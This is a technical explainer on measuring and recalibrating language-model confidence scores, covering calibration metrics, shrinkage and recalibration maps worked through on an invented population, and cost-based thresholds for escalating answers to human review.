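# Shrinking a model's confidence score and calibrating it against outcomes

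## Confidence scores, calibration and escalation: the basic terms

Many AI systems attach a number between 0 and 1 to each answer, estimating how likely the answer is to be right. Before any adjustment, this number is the raw confidence. Other software then sends high-scoring answers straight to the user or uses them to trigger some action, and sends low-scoring ones to a person for review or to a stronger, more expensive system. Engineers call handing over a low-scoring answer escalation, and the score below which it happens is the escalation threshold.

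Language models tend to be overconfident, so developers often pull the raw confidence score toward a middle value, such as 0.5 or the system's average accuracy, before comparing it with the threshold. Any function that takes a confidence score and returns another is a map, and one that pulls scores toward a central value is a shrinkage map. For example, a map that halves each score's distance from 0.5 turns 0.95 into 0.725. *Confidence as Control*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues of how language-model systems use confidence, describes the whole sequence as a score, an optional transformation, and a policy that turns the result into an action.

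The adjusted scores are more modest, but not necessarily more accurate. To tell whether answers with an adjusted score of 0.80 are right about 80% of the time, we need to know which answers were right, and the scores don't contain that information.

### Where raw confidence comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software can average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into a single score. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tried several ways of averaging on mathematics problems, using either the whole response or only the final answer. Because the model is trained to predict text, it can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. If it copies a figure wrongly in its second line, the wrong total that follows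 can still be a nearly certain continuation. With the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the same formula, the average over the whole response differed from the observed accuracy by about 5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by about 46 points on the harder GSMHard.

A simpler method is to ask the model for its confidence. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model a question and its own answer and requests a confidence from 0 to 100, which the software divides by 100. The study also uses a hybrid method called P(True), in which the model judges its answer true or false and the score is the probability of the token for "true". A percentage obtained by asking is also generated text, and the procedure does not tie it to how often the model has been right in the past. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports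 that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Larger models vary their percentages more, but the percentages can still be far off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, assigned a probability to each, and then attempted them. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the mean probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%). Selection may explain some of the gap, since choosing problems for their high scores tends to favor scores that are too high, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

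Agreement among samples is at least a frequency, but only of how often the model repeats an answer. The software puts the same question to the model many times (20 in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, 2026) and takes the share of samples that match the answer. A model with a stable misconception will produce the same wrong answer 20 times and score 1.0. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into human confidence to make the same point, that agreement with oneself measures reliability rather than validity. In its tests of four models, ten-sample agreement missed observed accuracy by 21 to 24 points on the question set SuperGPQA and by 4 to 13 points on OlympiadBench.

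Agreement among sampled answers sometimes matches accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) grouped sampled answers by meaning and found a good match when base models, which have had only their initial training on text, answered directly. The match broke down after instruction tuning, and also when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Researchers can therefore find a match for a given model, prompt and question set, but the method does not guarantee one.

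The last common source is a separate probe, a small model that researchers train on answers already marked right or wrong. Its input is often the main model's internal activations. A probe's score is the closest of these sources to an estimated frequency because the probe is trained on outcomes, but that training doesn't guarantee that its scores will match observed frequencies either. Zhang and colleagues included a similar trained verifier in their comparison. For Gemini 3.5 Flash acting as an agent, the verifier's scores differed from observed success rates by less than 3 points on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and by more than 22 on AppWorld, although it had graded outcomes to learn from in both. According to Li and colleagues, confidence signals all affect a later decision but share no single probabilistic meaning.

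### Calibration in a stated population

Scores are calibrated in a population of answers when, for every score p that occurs, a fraction p of the answers with that score is right. In symbols, P(right | score = p) = p. Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, which *Calibrate* (2022) traces to a table that Hallenbeck introduced in 1920 for assessing rain forecasts.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and no score strictly between 0 and 1 can match its outcome. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of ten cases that all have a confidence of 0.7. If seven of them turn out right, the scores are perfectly calibrated for those ten. Nakkiran and colleagues remark that the definition "depends crucially on the distribution" of questions and answers, and the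 gap in calibration between GSM8K and GSMHard shows how much. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set of questions and answers.

Population A is an invented example that illustrates the remaining terms. It consists of 1,000 answers from one system, whose raw confidence takes only three values.

| Raw confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
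|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| All | 1,000 | 705 | 0.705 | 0.13 |

The mean confidence is 0.835 and the accuracy is 0.705, so the system is overconfident by 13 percentage points overall. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each group. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and the three points for population A all lie below it.

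Real scores seldom take only three values, so evaluators first sort them into bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) complain in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that the resulting diagrams are unstable because they change with ad hoc choices about the bins. Chance can also affect the diagrams. If population A were a sample from a longer stream of answers, the shortfall at 0.60 would be weak evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated score of 0.60 would produce 110 or fewer right answers out of 200 about one time in twelve. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall at 0.95, where calibration would predict about 475 right answers and there are 400. Some versions of the diagram therefore include a band that shows how far a calibrated forecast could stray through chance alone, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends.

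Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. For population A, it is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13. This equals the overall gap only because all three groups err in the same direction. If one group were overconfident and another underconfident, their errors would partly cancel in the overall gap but not in the ECE, unless the evaluator put both groups in the same bin.

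The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting in the 1950s, is the mean squared difference between each confidence score and its outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and the calculation needs no bins. A right answer at 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the top group contributes 400 × 0.0025 + 100 × 0.9025 = 91.25. The other two groups contribute 75 and 50. Dividing the total by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.216. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

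A confidence score of 0.5 on every answer would give 0.25, compared with the system's 0.216. A score of 0.705 on every answer would give 0.208, slightly better than the system's own scores, even though a constant cannot distinguish one answer from another. The conjecture forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected scored 0.351, worse than a constant 0.5 would.

### Ranking and coverage

A separate property, discrimination, is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Population A has an AUROC of about 0.63. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a system that gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, even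 though its scores would be useless as probabilities.

In practice, too, two sets of scores can be similar on one property and differ on the other. The conjecture forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714 and an ECE of 0.513. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) reports on 23,391 candidate solutions to olympiad problems by gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model. The mean stated confidence was 0.790 and the accuracy was 0.518. The AUROC was almost the same as for the conjecture forecasts, at 0.721, but the ECE was only a little over half as large, at 0.278.

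*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) constructs the opposite case. Every answer has confidence 0.8 and 80% are right, so the ECE is zero, but the wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. A reader could predict these errors from the questions, but not from the confidence scores, which are all the same.

People do confuse calibration with separation. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-written peer reviews, describes its confidence scores as well calibrated because correct predictions average 0.91 and incorrect ones 0.72. The scores may well be calibrated, but those averages show only how far the scores separate right predictions from wrong ones. Population A also has a higher average for right answers (0.85) than for wrong ones (0.79), though the gap is smaller, and it is badly overconfident.

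Escalation means sending an answer to human review instead of acting on it. The usual rule, which *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies to content moderation, is to escalate answers that score below a threshold and trust the rest. Coverage is the share of answers that the system acts on without escalation. The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) gives an example in which a trained confidence scorer with a threshold of 0.53 has 62% coverage and 95% accuracy on the accepted answers. *Sem-Detect* reaches nearly the same accuracy, 94.7%, with a threshold of 0.80 and 79% coverage.

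The threshold is the lowest score accepted, not the accuracy of the accepted answers, most of which score above it. If the scores are calibrated, that accuracy cannot fall below the threshold. Population A's scores are not calibrated. A threshold of 0.80 accepts 800 answers, of which 595 are right, or 74.4%. An operator who believed that this threshold guaranteed at least 80% accuracy would be wrong, and could not tell from the scores alone.

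### Applying a map and checking the result

A map operates only on scores, while calibration is a relation between scores and outcomes. The halving map turns 0.95 into 0.725 whether 400 or 40 of the 500 answers at that score were right. Checking whether 0.725 describes those answers well requires counting the right ones.

Maps differ in how much they rely on counts of right and wrong answers. A fixed map has constants that its designer chose without looking at which answers were right. Ma and colleagues use one for a score based on disagreement between runs. They run the network several times with random parts switched off, measure how much its predictions for the answer tokens vary, and convert this variation to a number between 0 and 1 with a fixed decreasing function. The output looks like a probability, but its ECE ranged from 0.026 to 0.188 over 15 pairings of model and dataset, even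 after the researchers had tuned how much of the network to switch off.

A fitted map has constants, or a whole shape, estimated from answers already marked right or wrong. A fixed map may have the same formula, but it is chosen without using outcomes. For example, a developer who halves a score's distance to 0.5 out of habit is using a fixed map. The map would be fitted if the developer instead tried ten strengths of shrinkage on marked answers and kept the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

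The term "held-out" can be confusing because it has two senses. Ma and colleagues, following common practice, fit their maps on what they call a held-out calibration set. The answers in that set were held out from the model's training, but once they have been used to fit the map, they cannot independently test it. In the stricter sense that a test requires, held-out labels are marks on answers that were used neither to train the model nor to fit the map.

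"Calibrating" also has two meanings. In much of the machine-learning literature, it means fitting a map and applying it to the scores, and the output is called "calibrated confidence" because it went through this procedure. It can also mean checking whether scores agree with outcomes. Lane calls the first recalibration and reserves the term "calibration metrics" for the second. He also passes on the term "calibration gain" for the improvement in measured calibration error from recalibration. Like any other calibration figure, the gain has to be measured against outcomes, and it can be negative.

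## What shrinkage and recalibration maps do to a score

Common maps differ in shape, in how many constants they have, and in where those constants come from. Some are simple enough to work out by hand for the three raw scores in population A (0.95, 0.80 and 0.60). In each formula, p is the raw confidence.

### Linear shrinkage

Linear shrinkage moves every score the same fraction of the way toward a centre:

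new score = c + k(p − c)

A shrinkage map has two constants. The centre c is the one score the map leaves unchanged, and k, between 0 and 1, is the share of each score's distance from the centre that remains. With c = 0.5 and k = 0.6, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.77, 0.80 becomes 0.68, and 0.60 becomes 0.56. Setting k to 1 leaves every score unchanged, and setting it to 0 gives every answer the score c.

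The map also narrows the range of scores. With these constants, a raw score of 0 becomes 0.2 and a raw score of 1 becomes 0.8, so no answer can score above 0.8, even if the system is right every time it reports full confidence. Scores below the centre go up, so a raw score of 0.10 becomes 0.26, which is the wrong direction if the system is overconfident at the low end too.

### Maps on the log-odds scale

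Most of the other formulas work on odds. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.94. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single constant T:

new log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, which raises the odds to the power 1/T. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 has its odds reduced from 19 to √19, or about 4.36, which is a probability of 0.81. A score of 0.80 has its odds reduced from 4 to 2, giving 0.67, and 0.60 becomes 0.55. A temperature above 1 shrinks scores toward 0.5, and a temperature below 1 spreads them away from it. A score of exactly 0.5 stays the same at any temperature because its odds are 1.

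Developers usually fit T on marked answers by choosing the value that makes the observed outcomes most probable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found the method "surprisingly effective" on most of the image and document datasets it tested, and the method has been a standard baseline since. But the formula doesn't require fitting. A developer who reuses T = 2 from last year's model is applying a fixed map.

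For population A the two maps give similar results, except near 1. Linear shrinkage lowers 0.999 to just under 0.80, while temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers it only to 0.97. Temperature scaling can't change a score of exactly 1, which has infinite log-odds, and language models often state 100% confidence. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) address this in *DirEAG*, a method for combining several stated confidences, by first clipping every score to lie slightly inside the range from 0 to 1. The clipping limit then determines the adjusted score of every answer stated at 100%. With T = 2, such an answer ends up at 0.97 if the software clips at 0.999 and at 0.91 if it clips at 0.99.

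Platt scaling adds a second constant:

new log-odds = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

John Platt proposed Platt scaling in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is an unbounded number, not a probability. It fits a logistic regression from that output to the outcomes. For language models, the log-odds of the raw confidence replace the classifier's output. The slope a stretches or compresses the scores, and the intercept b shifts them all up or down. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out for problems with two classes.

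When the slope a is between 0 and 1, Platt scaling is also a shrinkage map. The score whose log-odds equal b/(1 − a) stays where it is, and all others move toward it. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for example, this centre is 0.27. The practical difference from temperature scaling is that the centre can be somewhere other than 0.5 and is determined by the marked answers.

Statisticians and psychologists use the same family under the name linear in log odds, and write it as

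new score = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Taking log-odds of both sides gives Platt's formula, with γ as the slope and ln δ as the intercept. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use this formula to push forecasts apart as well as together. They call the standard deviation of a set of forecasts its boldness, and look for the boldest version that still has, say, a 95% posterior probability of being calibrated given the outcomes. For forecasts of home wins in ice hockey, lowering that requirement from 99% to 95% widened the range from 26–78% to 10–91%. Their example of the opposite extreme is a forecaster who gives every home team a 53% chance because home teams won 53% of that season's games. Full shrinkage toward the average accuracy likewise gives every confidence score the same value.

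Beta calibration has three constants:

new log-odds = a × ln p + b × ln(1 − p) + c

Here c is an intercept, not a centre. Platt scaling is the case b = −a. Setting a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0 leaves every score unchanged. Separate slopes allow a stronger correction near 1 than near 0. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses this map to turn the votes of many language-model judges into a probability, and adds a penalty that pulls a, b and c toward 1, −1 and 0. The penalty shrinks the map toward no correction rather than shrinking the scores, so the fitted map changes the scores very little when there is little evidence for a correction.

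### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

The remaining maps have no fixed formula. In histogram binning, the developer divides the range of scores into intervals, measures the share of right answers in each, and replaces each later score with the share for its interval. The map therefore has one constant per interval. If the developer uses population A as the marked set and splits the range at 0.70, the upper interval holds 800 answers, of which 595 are right, so raw scores of 0.95 and 0.80 both become 0.74. The lower interval holds only the answers scored 0.60, and their scores become 0.55.

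This procedure doesn't require a higher interval to get a higher value. If by chance the marked answers around 0.9 did worse than those around 0.8, the map would reverse the order of the two groups. Isotonic regression prevents this by fitting the values closest to the outcomes, in squared error, that never decrease as the raw score rises. The number of distinct values depends on the data.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the solution. It starts with one block per answer, in order of raw score, and gives each block the average of its outcomes. Whenever a block has a lower average than the block before it, the algorithm merges the two, takes the average of the merged block, and checks again against the block before that. Take eight marked answers in rising order of confidence, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

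0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1

The second answer is right and the third is wrong, so the values fall from 1 to 0 and the algorithm merges them into a block with average 1/2. The fourth answer is also wrong, and 0 is less than 1/2, so it joins the block and the average drops to 1/3. That is still above the 0 of the first answer, so the block stays as it is. The fifth and sixth answers are both right and cause no violation. The seventh is wrong. It merges with the sixth for an average of 1/2, which is below the 1 of the fifth, so the fifth joins as well and the three share an average of 2/3. The last answer is right and stays alone. The fitted values are

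0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1

The result is a staircase whose lowest and highest steps each rest on one answer. A later answer with a raw score at the top would get an adjusted confidence of 100% based on a single success, which shows the method's weakness on small samples. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, a package that Meta uses to check substitute measurements, therefore recommend Platt scaling when the miscalibration is roughly monotone and isotonic regression only when there is a larger marked sample.

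### Why shrink at all

Shrinking is often good practice in statistics, but it is easy to apply the reasons for it to confidence scores even when the assumptions behind them do not hold.

The Bayesian argument concerns a rate estimated from a few trials. If a system has answered n questions of some kind and got r right, the observed rate r/n is a noisy estimate of its accuracy. A statistician who started out thinking that every accuracy between 0 and 1 was equally plausible would now estimate (r + 1)/(n + 2). Li's paper uses this formula to rank judges by accuracy. A little algebra turns it into linear shrinkage:

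(r + 1)/(n + 2) = 0.5 + [n/(n + 2)] × (r/n − 0.5)

So the centre is 0.5 and k = n/(n + 2), which means that more trials give less shrinkage. If the prior instead has mean c and counts for as much as m trials, the centre is c and k = n/(n + m).

The value k = 0.6 corresponds to n = 3. Justifying 0.5 + 0.6(p − 0.5) in this way therefore treats a stated confidence of 95% as a success rate observed in three trials, although raw confidence is not a success rate in any number of trials. Agreement among samples comes closer to fitting the argument, and with 20 samples k would be about 0.91. Even then, the shrinkage corrects only for the small number of samples, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in all 20 still scores 21/22, or about 0.95.

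A similar calculation applies when scores have normally distributed errors. Suppose true accuracies vary around c with variance τ², and each score equals the true accuracy plus random noise with variance σ². The best estimate of the accuracy is then c + k(p − c), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers. Choosing k = 0.6 means assuming that 60% of the variance is real and 40% is noise.

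The James–Stein argument needs no prior. Willard James and Charles Stein showed in 1961 that if someone measures three or more quantities at once, each with independent normal error of the same known variance σ², shrinking the measurements beats reporting them as they are. For m measurements x₁ to xₘ and any centre c chosen in advance, the shrinkage factor is

k = 1 − (m − 2)σ² / Σ(xᵢ − c)²

The estimates c + k(xᵢ − c) have a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. A badly chosen centre c removes most of the gain but does no harm on average. The guarantee is for the total, so an individual estimate can get worse.

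This theorem doesn't justify shrinking every kind of score, because it assumes that each measurement is centred on the quantity being measured. The observed accuracies of several groups of marked answers roughly satisfy that assumption, so the theorem supports pulling them toward one another, although k becomes unreliable when σ² has to be estimated from the same few answers. Raw confidence doesn't satisfy it. Population A's scores, for example, are systematically too high, by 15, 15 and 5 points. Averaging over more answers reduces noise but not overconfidence, so a formula for removing noise can't determine how much overconfidence to remove.

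When no outcomes are available, the designer has to choose c and k by assumption. A centre of 0.5 means that, before seeing the score, the designer considers right and wrong equally likely. That is a poor fit for a system that is usually right 90% of the time, or for a four-option test where guessing earns 25%. A centre at the system's average accuracy may be better informed, but finding that average requires marked answers, often from a public benchmark, and using it assumes that the new questions are about as hard. The value of k reflects the designer's belief about how much the model's confidence is exaggerated, perhaps based on an earlier model.

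Using more information to choose the centre can also give a worse result. With c = 0.705, the true average accuracy of population A, and k still at 0.6, the three scores become 0.85, 0.76 and 0.64, and all three are too high. Shrinking toward the average accuracy moves the average score only part of the way there, from 0.835 to 0.783. The straight line that best fits the outcomes in population A has k = 0.74 and c = 0.34. The value 0.34 is not a natural choice of centre, but it is this low because the line has to lower all the scores as well as bring them closer together.

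### What happens to the order of the answers

A map is strictly increasing if a higher raw score always gives a higher adjusted score, and such a map cannot change the AUROC. Linear shrinkage is strictly increasing when k is above 0, Platt scaling is when its slope is positive, and temperature scaling of a single confidence score always is.

A strictly increasing map g leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC is an average over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and each pair's contribution depends only on which score is higher or whether they tie. If the right answer scores x and the wrong one y, then g(x) > g(y) exactly when x > y, and g(x) = g(y) exactly when x = y, so every pair contributes the same amount before and after the map. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) states the result in this form and concludes that AUROC carries no information about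 calibration. For the same reason, no strictly increasing map can make a system's scores separate right answers from wrong ones if they didn't before. Darmon and colleagues list poor discrimination as a fault that calls for a new model or a new score.

If the raw scores are worse than random on the marked answers, the fitted slope can be negative, and the map then reverses the order of the scores. Xu and colleagues prevent this by writing the slope as a function that is always positive. But they fit a separate intercept for each of the five prompts they use to ask for confidence, some cautious and some bold, so the order can still change between prompts, though not within one. For example, a 0.80 given under a cautious prompt may come out above a 0.90 given under a bold one. The proof covers only a single map applied to all the answers.

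Isotonic regression is an exception because it is only weakly increasing. It never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal. In the example with eight answers, the fit raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.81 because merging scores into blocks turns wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which count ½ each. This gain comes from fitting to the outcomes of those same eight answers. On other answers, the merging can just as easily turn correctly ordered pairs into ties.

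Histogram binning creates more ties. The two-interval map for population A gives answers scored 0.95 and 0.80 the same new score, although 80% of the first group and 65% of the second are right. AUROC falls from 0.63 to 0.57, while the ECE on these answers is exactly zero. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against binning for systems that decline to answer when confidence is low, because the choice among tied answers is effectively random. They cite a 2024 comparison in which binning consistently lowered AUROC.

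Temperature scaling is a less obvious exception. Many classifiers, and language models choosing a next token, produce a number called a logit for each option. The software exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities, and the confidence is the probability of the top option. Temperature scaling in this setting divides all the logits by T first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes it as preserving the ranking of predictions, which is true of the options within one question: the top option stays on top, so accuracy cannot change. The ranking of different questions by confidence is another matter. If rⱼ is the probability of option j divided by that of the top option, at T = 1, the confidence at temperature T is

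1 / (1 + Σ rⱼ^(1/T))

where the sum runs over all the options except the top one. With two options the sum has a single term, and a question with a larger r has a lower confidence at every temperature. With three or more, the answer depends on how the remaining probability is spread.

Rabanser and Papernot compare two questions with three options each. The first has logits −2, −3 and −3, so two options trail the top one by a moderate distance. The second has logits 0, −0.1 and −3, so one option is almost level with the top one and the third is far behind. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, and the first question ranks higher. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, and the second ranks higher. The order changes at a temperature of about 1.7. Raising the temperature increases the probability of the second question's distant option the most in relative terms, but the first question's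 two lower options together gain more probability, so its confidence drops faster.

They argue that such swaps are rare, since the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This understates the effect, because in their own example the pair stays swapped at every temperature above the crossing point. In their experiments on photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of all three networks they tested but hardly changed how well confidence picked out the right answers. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the answers, helped most. The exception therefore seems small in practice, at least for image classifiers.

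### The effect on population A

Unlike AUROC, the Brier score can move in either direction under a strictly increasing map. Guthrie and Franck use a decomposition from the 1970s that makes the reason visible. With answers grouped by score,

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's score and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and uncertainty is the overall accuracy times one minus itself. For the raw scores of population A, calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0185 − 0.0102 + 0.2080 = 0.2163. A strictly increasing map changes each group's score but keeps the same answers in the group. It can't change resolution or uncertainty, because they depend only on which answers are in each group and how many are right. It can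 change only the calibration term, which rises if the new scores are further from the accuracies and falls if they are closer.

Linear shrinkage with c = 0.5 and k = 0.6 cuts the calibration term from 0.0185 to 0.0007 and the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.198. The gaps between score and accuracy are now 3, 3 and 1 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.026, down from 0.13. Stronger shrinkage, with k = 0.2, lowers the scores to 0.59, 0.56 and 0.52, which are all too low, and the Brier score rises to 0.222, worse than with no map. With c = 0.5, shrinkage improves population A's Brier score when k is between about 0.26 and 1 and worsens it when k is lower. The AUROC is the same for every k above 0.

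| Map | Constants fitted to A? | 0.95 becomes | 0.80 becomes | 0.60 becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.130 | 0.216 | 0.63 |
| Linear, c = 0.5, k = 0.6 | No | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.026 | 0.198 | 0.63 |
| Linear, c = 0.5, k = 0.2 | No | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.63 |
| Linear, c = 0.705, k = 0.6 | Centre only | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.078 | 0.205 | 0.63 |
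| Temperature, T = 2 | No | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.012 | 0.198 | 0.63 |
| Platt, a = 0.47, b = −0.01 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.63 |
| Binning, split at 0.70 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.57 |
| Isotonic regression | Yes | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.63 |

Isotonic regression returns the three observed accuracies because accuracy already rises with the score, leaving no groups to merge. Its Brier score, 0.1978 before rounding, is the lowest that any map of these scores can reach on population A. The fixed linear map reaches 0.1985, achieving about 96% of the possible improvement without using any outcomes. Binning has a perfect ECE but a worse Brier score than the fixed map, because merging the two upper groups reduced resolution.

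ECE gives 5 points of overconfidence the same weight at a score of 0.55 as at 0.95, although at 0.95 it means twice as many errors as the score implies. Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose a measure that penalizes errors at high scores more heavily, the calibrated size ratio. Each wrong answer contributes 1/(1 − score), right answers contribute nothing, and the total divided by the number of answers should be close to 1 for calibrated scores. Population A has a ratio of 2.75 before any map, so a calibrated system would need 2.75 times as many answers to produce such errors by chance. Linear shrinkage with k = 0.6 lowers the ratio to 0.97, which leaves high scores slightly too cautious. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers it to 1.05, which leaves them slightly too confident.

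The fixed maps do well because they happen to suit population A. Its raw scores exceed 0.5 by 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, and its accuracies exceed 0.5 by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Each accuracy is therefore between half and two-thirds as far from 0.5 as the raw score, and k = 0.6 falls in that range. T = 2 is close to the best temperature, about 2.1, for the same reason. If another system's answers at 0.95 were right 95% of the time, the same linear map would create an 18-point gap between score and accuracy, so the drop in ECE from 0.13 to 0.026 on population A can't be assumed for other systems.

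## How an escalation threshold depends on the map

A map changes what happens to an answer only when it moves the answer's score across the escalation threshold. Whether that helps depends on how the operator chose the threshold. The simplest case to analyse is a threshold calculated from costs.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs L and acting on a right one costs nothing. A review costs c and always produces the right answer. (In this section c is a cost, not the centre of a map.) If q is the probability that an answer is right, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, while reviewing it costs c either way. Acting is at least as cheap when (1 − q)L ≤ c, which rearranges to

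q ≥ 1 − c/L

With L = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.75. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.5 when an error costs twice as much as a review, 0.9 when an error costs ten times as much, and 0.98 when it costs fifty times as much. If a review costs more than an error, the threshold is negative and no answer is worth reviewing. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), a study of when language models hand decisions to people, proves that if the estimates of q are perfectly calibrated, 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost.

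C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, related the error rate to the share of inputs rejected. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the penalties in Chow's version as 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount c for declining. This is the case L = 1, with a threshold of 1 − c.

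Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table of four costs, one for each combination of prediction and true class. To apply his formula to escalation, treat "act" and "escalate" as the two predictions and "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. The threshold is then A/(A + B), where

A = cost(act, wrong) − cost(escalate, wrong)

B = cost(escalate, right) − cost(act, right)

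With the costs above, A = L − c and B = c, so the threshold is again 1 − c/L. The longer form is useful when the costs are more complicated. Elkan points out that refusing a legitimate card payment annoys the customer. If escalating a right answer similarly adds 1 to the cost of the review, B rises from 1 to 2 and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.60.

Elkan also warns against measuring the four costs from different baselines, citing a dataset of German loan applicants. The dataset's cost table assigns 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A designer can make a similar mistake with escalation. *LLM Performance Predictors* describes the cost of reviewing a wrong answer as the review cost minus the cost of the error avoided. That is reasonable, but a designer who subtracts L for each error caught and also adds L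 for each error missed counts the same loss twice. With L = 4 and c = 1, this double counting raises the escalation threshold from 0.75 to 0.875.

An operator can know the cost of review more accurately than the cost of an error. The same study calculates the cost of review as reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly rate, but it estimates the cost of an error from projected business losses as customers leave over uncaught mistakes. The threshold is sensitive to that forecast. If the true L is 2 instead of 4, the threshold should be 0.5, and if it is 8, the threshold should be 0.875.

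### When the reviewer can be wrong

Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) therefore sets the cost of passing a case to an expert at the expert's own error plus a penalty for asking. If the reviewer is right with probability r, and a reviewer's error costs the same L, escalation costs c + (1 − r)L. Acting is at least as cheap when

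q ≥ r − c/L

The earlier rule applies when the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right 85% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.60, because a review removes less of the risk. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) reaches the same condition for systems that pass cases to a second model. They should do so when the expected reduction in error exceeds the cost of the second model.

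The reviewer's accuracy can also vary from question to question, and then no single threshold on the first model's confidence is optimal. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on each of two questions, and the reviewer is right 95% of the time on questions like the first and 70% on questions like the second. Review adds 35 points of accuracy on the first question and 10 on the second, so with c/L = 0.25 only the first is worth reviewing. Even perfectly calibrated confidence would be 60% on both questions, so any threshold would send both to the reviewer or neither.

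### The equivalent threshold on raw scores

Let g be a strictly increasing map and t a threshold on the adjusted scores. An answer passes when g(p) ≥ t. Because g preserves order, this happens exactly when

p ≥ g⁻¹(t)

where g⁻¹(t) is the raw score that the map turns into t. Applying the map and thresholding at t therefore gives the same decisions as leaving the scores alone and thresholding them at g⁻¹(t).

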